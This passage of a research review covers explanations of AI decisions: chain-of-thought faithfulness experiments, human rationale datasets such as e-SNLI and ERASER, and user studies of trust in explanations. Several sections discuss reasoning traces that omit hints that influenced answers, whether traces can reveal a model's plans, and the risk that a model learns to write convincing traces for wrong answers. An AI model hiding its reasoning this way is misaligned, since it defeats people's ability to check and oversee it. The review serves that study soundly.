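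But a similar pattern of mistakes doesn't show that the same process produced them. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments from psychology can be used on models if researchers assume only that a model responds to its input in measurable ways. Using a human personality questionnaire requires a much stronger assumption, that the model has the mental structure the questionnaire was designed for. By this standard, comparing a model's answers with and without a hint is a sound test, but concluding that the model has poor introspection, or that it lied, requires further evidence.

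Models are also much easier to test than people. A person who notices one swapped photograph starts looking for others, so Johansson and colleagues had to recalculate their results without the later cases. A model can start each run with no record of the last one, so researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times with the hint and a thousand times without, which would be impossible with a shopper in the stocking study.

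Researchers who control the software can repeat a run with the same random choices, which affect which word comes next, and change only the hint. They can then say what would have happened in an individual case, which wasn't possible for any one student in the detergent study. This is harder with a commercial model on a company's servers, where, as Li and colleagues note, methods for speeding up the output add some uncertainty.

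Researchers can also observe and alter a model's internal activity, although their methods still capture only part of it. Morris and colleagues had to infer people's weights from their choices, and different sets of weights can sometimes lead to the same choices.

The shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their explanations are most like the reasons a model gives after its answer. A reasoning trace is more like the notes someone makes while working on a problem.

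### Leaving out one cause doesn't make the other reasons false

When an explanation leaves out a hint that influenced the decision, the explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still have influenced the decision too. Most decisions have several causes, and people normally mention only one or two. A student may have named the detergent Tide both because the word "ocean" brought it to mind and because their mother used it. If she had used another brand, the same word might have brought nothing to mind.

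To find out whether a stated reason mattered, researchers have to change that reason. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question in 40 runs out of 100, and in 70 when a hint points to B. With or without the hint, its reasoning trace justifies B with a calculation based on the weight of a sample. The researchers keep the hint but change the weight so that the calculation favours C. If the model still answers B in 70 runs, the calculation probably didn't affect the answer. If it answers B in only 30, both the calculation and the hint affected its answers.

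Researchers can also alter the reasoning trace itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. This often changed the answer on some tasks, which means the model was relying on what it had written. On other tasks the answer hardly ever changed, so the written reasoning had little effect on it.

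*Choice blindness in financial decision making* examined what people said when they failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped their choice. In 62% of these responses, people stuck to their original preferences, and only 20% implied a significant change. Their reasons apparently reflected mostly stable preferences, even though they were defending an option they had not picked.

A model's trace may leave out more when a hint is easy to use. A model can copy a leaked answer without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints complicated enough that models had to reason through them in writing. The traces then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. If this holds for other tasks, traces should be most useful for catching plans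 too complicated for a model to carry out without writing them down, and least useful for catching simple biases, such as a preference for option A.

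## Evidence from datasets of human explanations used to grade AI

AI researchers have paid people to write hundreds of thousands of short explanations, and they use many of these to grade explanations from models. Typically, an annotator reads a text, gives it a label such as "positive review", and says why the label fits. A model then does the same task, and researchers score its explanation by how closely it matches the annotator's. The score is only useful if the annotators gave good reasons and a good explanation from a model would resemble theirs.

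Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) introduced *e-SNLI*, one of the largest of these datasets. Each item has two sentences and a label for whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The 6,325 workers explained labels that other people had already chosen. They highlighted the words they thought essential and then wrote an explanation using them. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed, and one worker explained that holding a stick means using your hands. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined the e-SNLI highlights with six other datasets, on subjects such as film reviews and medical trials, to make a standard test called *ERASER*.

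### Scoring a match

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes an e-SNLI example with a sentence about five children playing soccer, followed by one about ten children playing. The human annotators highlighted "five" and "ten", while GPT-4 Turbo highlighted "children" and "ten".

Precision is the share of the model's words that the people also chose, which is 1/2. Recall is the share of the people's words that the model found, which is also 1/2. The usual score, F1, combines them:

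F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, highlighted "children" and "playing" and so scored 0.

These scores should be compared with those from picking words at random. Across the e-SNLI items, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.53 when given the number of words to pick, while picking the same number at random gave 0.27. On a fact-checking dataset, it averaged 0.43 and random picking gave 0.34. Three smaller models scored below random picking on that dataset.

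Written explanations are harder to score. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to label and explain the items, then compared its explanations with human ones using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The model scored 22.40, and a third person's explanations, compared with the same human ones, scored 22.51, so by this measure the model explained about as well as a person. But when the researchers read its explanations for items it had labelled correctly, only about 35% were right. Because automatic scoring is unreliable, researchers who use e-SNLI often compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023).

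### Three types of human explanation

Tan (2021) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that these datasets treat three different things as the same.

| Type | What it gives | Tan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal mechanism | How to get from the text to the label | The claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 is true, because "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and July 1, 1997 is when "it" came out |
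| Evidence | The relevant parts of the text | The sentence that introduces the album and the sentence that gives the date |
| Procedure | A rule that anyone can follow | Tom Brady is married to Gisele Bündchen, because the words "and his wife" come between their names |

A proximal mechanism is the closest of these to what people usually mean by an explanation, and corresponds to Aristotle's efficient cause. It is still incomplete, since Tan's example leaves out what a year is. In Tan's view, evidence alone doesn't explain anything because it doesn't show how the highlighted words lead to the label. The ERASER test uses only this kind of evidence.

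People can follow a procedure without knowing why it works, as when they use a cash machine. A procedure can also fail without warning. For example, a rule that two people are married if "and his wife" comes between their names gives the wrong answer for "John and his wife met Mary", because John isn't married to Mary.

### The questions annotators answered

The question "Why does this text have this label?" is too open to produce consistent answers. Tan points out that an annotator could truthfully reply that the label is there to train a classifier, which explains the label by its purpose (a final cause). Researchers therefore ask narrower questions, but they don't all ask the same ones.

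One team asked annotators to mark the most important words in a film review that would tell someone to see the film, and said they didn't need to mark everything. Another team asked for all the words that reflect the reviewer's opinion. An annotator who marked five of a review's twenty enthusiastic words would do well on the first task but badly on the second. A third team asked people to watch a video of someone driving, imagine being a driving instructor, and explain the driver's actions. Tan could not find the exact question annotators were asked in 8 of 18 papers that had collected written explanations.

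Some labels give annotators nothing to highlight. In a dataset about personal attacks on Wikipedia, annotators highlighted the attacks, so they were supposed to highlight nothing in a polite comment. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that highlights covered 35% of the words in attacking comments on average and less than 5% in the others. A model that highlights "thanks" in a polite comment would get no credit, even if that word determined its answer.

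### Labelling without being able to explain

Tan's main argument, which builds on Wilson and Keil's example of drivers, is that people who can label a text can't necessarily explain the label. Most people know that they shouldn't slap a stranger, but few could give the moral theory behind this. When people are asked how they reached a judgement, the reasons they report are also often inaccurate. And people readily explain labels that are wrong, so the fact that someone wrote an explanation is not evidence that it is good.

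The argument is strongest for what Tan calls discovery tasks, in which the label comes from the world rather than human judgement. Examples are predicting which messages will become popular and whether a medical treatment will work. People often don't know the answers to these tasks, so they can't write explanations reliable enough to grade a model against. Most datasets of explanations are for emulation tasks, in which the model is supposed to copy a judgement that people can already make.

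Even in emulation tasks, some explanations are empty. One e-SNLI item pairs a sentence about men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival with a second sentence stating that men are attending a festival. The annotator's explanation, "The men are attending the festival", just repeats the second sentence. For another item, about bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, the annotator explained why there must be a bike competition, but the second sentence doesn't mention one.

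These examples are not typical. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11% of explanations that followed an empty template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". They estimate that 9.6% of the explanations in the final dataset are wrong, including 19.6% of those for entailment. Entailment is hardest to explain because the second sentence often repeats part of the first, which leaves little to say. The workers were also paid for a task they could finish faster by writing less.

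So on this task, people who can label the sentences can usually also give an adequate reason. We should expect this for strict inference, because anyone can check that five children are not ten without knowing how the annotator thought about it. These human explanations are good enough to help judge whether a model's argument is valid, provided nobody treats them as the only valid arguments. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* proposes using formal proofs instead, which would remove the need to compare wording.

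Human explanations are less dependable when people have to weigh evidence. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had three annotators highlight evidence for and against claims about climate change. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, didn't specify where or since when. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. DeYoung and colleagues report much higher figures for six of their datasets, between 0.62 and 0.85, but some of those figures compare each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates the agreement.

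Highlights can also be incomplete when the annotator understands the text. Carton and colleagues tested human highlights by giving models only the highlighted words, and then only the remaining words. An annotator who highlighted evidence for the claim about *No Way Out* left out the album's title. A person could fill that in, but a model given only the highlights lost nearly all its confidence in its original answer. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator had marked one insult and missed another, so removing the marked one made almost no difference to the model's output.

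A poor result on this test sometimes reflects a weakness in the model rather than in the annotator's explanation. One annotator sensibly highlighted "sits" and "laying" to show that two descriptions of a man on a couch conflict, but the model had apparently not learned that sitting and lying down conflict.

### One label, several reasons

People who explain well may still give different explanations for the same label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 pairs of sentences. Unlike the e-SNLI workers, their annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. In one pair, the speaker in the first sentence is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called this a contradiction for different reasons. One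 said the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

The researchers found very different reasons for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. They had mostly chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

*LiTEx* (2025) gives a much higher figure for e-SNLI by sorting explanations into eight kinds, such as those based on word meanings or social customs. Of 1,002 items, 613 (61%) had more than one kind of explanation for the same label. This is a looser standard, because two explanations can fall into different categories without disagreeing much. In one example, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One's reason was that people don't usually wear them together, and the other's was that nobody wears a tank top in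 Alaska. If the answer key contained only the first explanation, a model that gave the second would get full marks for its highlights but poor marks for its sentence.

The explanations used to grade AI also depend partly on who wrote them. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found that one annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 16%. They also found that some annotators gave similar reasons for different labels. For example, two annotators might both note that the first sentence doesn't mention something, but one would choose "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

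The same person's reasons can change too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to judge a sentence against a written description, and later against the photograph it described. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. The annotator kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. The photograph provided new evidence, so these changes aren't inconsistent, but they do mean that we can infer little about someone's reason from their label.

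### Why matching people doesn't show what a model did

Even if every text came with a complete set of excellent human reasons, a match with them would show only that an explanation is plausible, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, because the annotators knew nothing about how the model chose its label.

This problem arises in practice because models can often do well for bad reasons. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model labelled 67% of items correctly from the second sentence alone, because words such as "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. A model might be given "Nobody is playing" after a sentence about children playing soccer, and answer "contradiction" only because of the word "nobody". A faithful explanation would highlight that word alone. If the human key is "children", "playing" and "nobody", this explanation has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, so it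 scores 0.5. The model could raise its score to 1 by highlighting all three words, but that would misrepresent how it chose its answer.

DeYoung and colleagues accept this point, and ERASER measures faithfulness separately by removing the words a model highlighted and checking whether its confidence drops. An explanation's faithfulness score can differ from its score for matching human highlights. Brandl and Eberle found that technical methods for finding influential words often picked out formatting, such as the marker for the start of a text, which no annotator would highlight.

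Tests of faithfulness have also given conflicting results. Brandl and Eberle found that the words models named when asked for their reasons were overall at least as faithful as the words people chose, and more faithful than those found by technical methods. Fayyaz and colleagues found that technical methods were more faithful than asking the model. The two studies used different tasks and methods, and Brandl and Eberle considered only correct answers, so neither result settles which approach is more faithful.

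### Training and communication

Human explanations can be useful for training models even if they are a poor standard for grading them. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation first and another to choose a label from that explanation alone. When the label was correct, about 64% of the explanations were too, compared with 35% for a model that chose its label first. Label accuracy was slightly lower, at 82% rather than 84%. Shortcuts also help models less with explanations than with labels. A model that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but could explain only about 7 of them.

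In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout and colleagues (2019) compared a model trained on human highlights with one trained without them. Human judges thought the first model's explanations supported its decisions better. The highlights made the explanations more plausible, but this result doesn't show that they made them more faithful.

Plausibility may be enough when the reader can check the reasons. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to assess. A model could, for example, list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. People's explanations are a sensible guide to writing such arguments because they show what people think is worth mentioning. But a reader who wants to know whether the model itself relied on a patient's age or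 race needs a faithful explanation, not just a good argument.

### Current practice and language models as judges

Many researchers still grade AI explanations by how well they match human ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that most studies of plausibility either ask people for ratings or compare the model's explanation with a human one, and that they usually ignore both the variety of valid reasons and the expertise of the people involved. Brandl and Eberle treat human highlights as the correct answer, and report that models' agreement with them on the climate claims was only 0.12 to 0.24. The people's agreement with each other was also low, at 0.36.

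One partial solution is to collect several human explanations and compare the model's with the closest one, as *LiTEx* does. This is fairer, but a model still loses marks for a valid reason that none of the annotators thought of, and may lose them even when its reason is better than theirs. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people sometimes judge models' explanations to be stronger than the crowdworkers' explanations used as a reference.

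Other researchers replace the key with a language model judge. In *FaithLens* (2025), for example, a GPT model scores explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. An explanation could do well on all three and still be unfaithful. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also reports that changing only the explanation can change a judge's verdict on the same answer.

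Language models used as judges also don't reliably agree with experts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on whether selected passages justified the outcome of human rights cases. The models' agreement with the expert was fair at best, and the models often disagreed about the same document. The study used only 30 documents, so the exact figures are uncertain.

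What we ask judges matters as much as what we ask annotators. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied how 20 models explain rejected requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough for rejection. A model mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be rejected again.

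Judges passed nearly all such explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge could spot the bad ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Unlike film reviews and climate claims, these decisions followed written rules, so a program could work out which changes would reverse each one. This let Arunkumar V check the judges' verdicts exactly, without any human explanations.

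## Experiments that show AI explanations to users

Researchers can show an AI system's explanations to people and measure the effects, instead of comparing the explanations with human ones. Suppose a lender uses a system that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. After reading its explanations, the lender may feel that they understand the system better, or they may predict its outputs more accurately, make better loans, or stop accepting its wrong predictions. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

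### Feeling that one understands

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people have an illusion of explanatory depth about AI systems. Participants played private lenders on an invented website, where a system estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The explanations were feature attributions, which used coloured shading to show how far each fact about the borrower moved the estimate up or down from 32%, the share of borrowers in the data who had defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points.

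Forty people took part while a researcher watched by video call, and another 107 took part alone online. They explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the system worked, predicted its outputs for new loans, and then saw how well they had done. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| When they gave the rating | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
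| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group showed the usual illusion, since their ratings fell when they tried to explain the system. The study had no comparison group that only repeated the ratings, but the drop of 0.65 points is much larger than the drop Meyers and colleagues found in people who only copied text. The online group wrote their explanations in about seven minutes, compared with eleven for the supervised group, and barely changed their ratings until they saw their results. Writing an explanation apparently doesn't expose gaps in people's understanding unless they make some effort.

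Both groups had good reason to lower their ratings. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers on the eight test questions and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9, so the explanations had taught them very little about how the system behaved overall. The explanations made the online group feel more knowledgeable, by 0.42 points, although some of that increase may have come from spending longer with the system.

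Many researchers still measure only whether people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when a language model added written explanations to the system's visual ones. If Chromik's experiment had stopped after participants explored the explanations, they would also have seemed to benefit.

### Predicting what the system will do

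People can also be wrong about how predictable a system is. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested this in *Perceived System Predictability* with 200 people and a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up a score for each word, so it makes consistent mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good" as positive. Participants studied 20 labelled reviews, predicted the labels of new ones, and rated how predictable the program was.

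Some participants used versions of the program that added random noise to the word scores, so the same review could get different labels. They made fewer correct predictions, as expected, but rated the program as no less predictable. Across all participants, the correlation between rated predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. The noisy versions came without explanations, so explanations can't have hidden the noise. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own opinion of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. Each noisy group had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in the ratings.

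Other participants used the version without noise and saw which words had mattered, either as highlights or as a bar chart. Both formats contained the same information, and neither improved people's predictions. But people who saw highlights rated the program as more predictable than those who saw bar charts did, and also trusted it less.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations mainly affect people's feelings, an explanation without any content might work nearly as well as a real one. This idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first. When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed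 when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copying machine.

These percentages come from small groups, since the 120 people were split across six conditions. The empty reason also stopped working when the experimenter had 20 pages to copy, which suggests that people pay attention to reasons when a favour inconveniences them. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) found that people agreed less often when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled, so they must have noticed what the reason was. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts more than 1,500 citations of the original experiment and finds that even recent ones often repeat its conclusion without scepticism.

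*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the experiment to AI with an app that appeared to recommend meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated and how certain it was, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

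All ten people who saw real explanations and nine of the ten who saw empty ones agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, but only two of those who saw no explanation did. Four people in each of the groups that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

With ten people per group, the difference in salad choices could be due to chance. The explanations also weren't entirely empty, since one told people that following the recommendation would get them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise.

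*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a better control. Participants judged how large the error in a model's prediction was, and some read an explanation that a language model had written for a different prediction. These explanations were as fluent and detailed as the real ones.

| What participants read | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
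| Explanation of this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation reliably improved people's judgements. The real explanations clearly raised their confidence. The misplaced ones seem to have raised it too, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Everyone could also see the model's inputs and a feature attribution, so the written explanations may have added little.

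People don't accept every explanation, though. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation that highlights the wrong part of a picture gives people a reason to doubt the system, while an empty sentence gives them nothing to object to. The source may matter too. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier study in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had written them.

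### Reading more into an explanation than it says

People can also misuse an accurate explanation by drawing conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and asked them to answer questions using one explanation at a time.

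Several people misread the feature attributions. Suppose an attribution shows that an applicant's three existing loans lowered their score by 5 points. This doesn't show whether a fourth loan would raise or lower the score, because the system may treat three loans as worse than either two or four. But one participant saw that three facts had counted against an applicant and concluded that their values were too low and the applicant should increase them. Participants rarely concluded that they couldn't answer a question from an explanation. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that.

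Showing people all the explanations at once didn't reliably help, even though together they contained every answer. Most people chose a favourite and used it for everything. When another explanation seemed to support their mistaken reading, they took this as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Some saw feature attributions, and others saw curves that showed how an applicant's score would change if one fact about the applicant changed. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information needed. Before the test, some participants practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation. For others, the chatbot also showed a different explanation that did contain the answer.

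| Practice before the test | Recognised unanswerable questions, attributions | Recognised unanswerable questions, curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the fuller version of the chatbot probably learned what the explanations meant, rather than just learning to answer "cannot tell" more often, because they also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% compared with 67.6% for attributions). About three-quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation in front of them, so people evidently want to know many things that a single explanation can't tell them.

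These mistakes resemble the illusion of explanatory depth, but better self-knowledge might not prevent them. Someone can be modest about how well they understand a credit-scoring system and still misread a chart, because the chart has no note explaining which conclusions it supports.

### Decisions made with an AI system's help

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help, explanations did reduce overreliance when the mazes were hard, though not when they were easy.

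Schuff and colleagues cite Haag's more recent meta-analysis of experiments on how explanations affect people's performance with decision-support systems. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. People performed better with the help of systems that gave explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason.

Explanations from language models have similar effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

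In *GRAPHIONALE* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues tested whether people use a language model's reasons better when the reasons are shown as a diagram instead of text. Both versions contained the same claims, but the diagram had lines linking each claim to those it supported or opposed. For each of 15 puzzles, the 204 participants gave an answer, read the model's reasons and could then change their answer. On five of the puzzles, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

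Some participants were given verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park from an hourly list of that person's activities. With the diagram, they followed the model's wrong reasons less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 points on hard puzzles. Other participants had to complete a pattern of shapes, and they did worse with the diagram. They rejected sound reasons more often, by 19 points, and corrected the model's errors less often, by 23 points.

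People were less satisfied with the diagram on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it hurt. A company that chose between the two formats based on user satisfaction would have chosen the wrong one for both kinds of puzzle.

### False trust in a language model's answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that language model users now see. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

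Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition, which was either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

False trust is the share of the answers a person accepted that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

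| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

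Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost the same share of wrong ones. They also made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments on both sides.

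The argument for the answer fits the conclusion better, because people who read it accepted more answers, both right and wrong. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that every kind of explanation may have helped a little, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

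The results also depended on what people knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements in each case.

| What people saw with the answer | Knew the solution | Might find it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
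| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best without any explanation, presumably because they could compare the answer with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance with the answer alone and somewhat better with any kind of explanation. Splitting 25 people this way leaves few judgements in some cells, particularly in the column for people who said they knew the solution, and some of those people may have been wrong about that.

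Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet a model other than R1 wrote the arguments, so they couldn't be reports of how R1 reached its answer.

### When people want an explanation at all

Nearly all of these experiments showed people an explanation whether they wanted one or not, but outside the laboratory people can ignore explanations. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that people look for an explanation when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better, or add to their understanding of something they care about. They may avoid one they expect to be upsetting or useless. For example, someone planning their savings with an AI system might skip the section on what could go wrong.

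People can misjudge all of these benefits. For example, people with an illusion of explanatory depth may not read the explanations that would correct it. Someone who thinks the system is usually right may see no reason to check. Beretta and Rinzivillo base their theory on general research about curiosity and don't test it on users of AI systems.

In Schuff's experiment, some participants could type their own sentences to see how the program labelled them, but 21% never tried it, even though they knew they would have to predict its labels. Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 people a medical chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to people's trust in the migraine diagnosis. It may have made some difference for temporal arteritis, but that result wasn't statistically significant either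 (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people get little from explanations of diseases they already know. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Explanations as a way to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the leading account of when explanations improve decisions. It argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if the system draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighting the words that influenced a film review's label provides no such shortcut, because people still have to read the review and decide for themselves.

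The cost of checking matters because people have limited time. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

In Palod's experiment, half of the answers were wrong and each mistake cost 25 cents, so a perfect check was worth 12.5 cents on average. Hardly anyone would work through a very hard physics problem for that. An explanation that reduced the check to a few seconds could make it worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret their results with mazes in the same way. In an easy maze, people can easily check the answer without an explanation, so an explanation saves them little effort.

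Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging a person's reliance on a system by its outcome and judging it by whether the strategy was sensible. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. If the user accepts a wrong answer, they relied on the system too much when judged by the outcome, but accepting it was a sensible strategy if they had no way of checking. Most of the experiments judge people by outcomes, so some of what they count as overreliance may be reasonable.

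The account fits several results. Sources and contradictions, which both give a reader something to check, helped Kim's participants reject wrong answers. The explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness* were fluent but gave people no evident way to check the prediction, and people were no better at judging it with the explanations than without them. Palod's participants needed no explanation when they already knew the solution.

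Participants who couldn't solve a problem had no means of verifying the answer, yet 59% of their judgements were correct with a reasoning trace and 47% without one. If this difference is real, they may have been checking the reasoning itself. Participants of all levels accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Readers may therefore be able to tell from a confused trace that something is wrong, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves. They would lose this signal if a model learned to write equally convincing traces for wrong answers.

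The experiment with diagrams partly supports the account. On verbal puzzles, the diagram let people inspect one step at a time, and they caught more errors. On visual puzzles, they had to keep comparing abstract claims with the shapes, and they caught fewer. But people reported that the diagram took more effort than text on both kinds of puzzle, so if it made checking easier on the verbal ones, it didn't feel easier. The benefit may come partly from making people work harder. It was larger among people who enjoy demanding thought, but the diagram also made them reject more sound reasons.

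If researchers decide that an explanation made checking easier only after seeing that it improved decisions, no result could count against the account. A fair test would separately measure how much effort checking takes. One group could look for a mistake that the researchers had planted in each explanation. The time they took should predict which explanations help a second group make better decisions.

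People also use explanations for more than deciding whether to accept an answer. Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change, and a developer may want to know that a program ignores the "n't" in "wasn't". The account barely covers these uses.

Fok and Weld think that in most tasks people can't easily check an AI's answer, whatever explanation comes with it. A lender, for example, can't verify today that a borrower will default next year. One alternative is to show the lender how confident the system is. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the system's confidence brought people's trust more into line with its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they still couldn't tell which of its equally confident answers were wrong.

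## Evidence from researchers' explanations of what happens inside models

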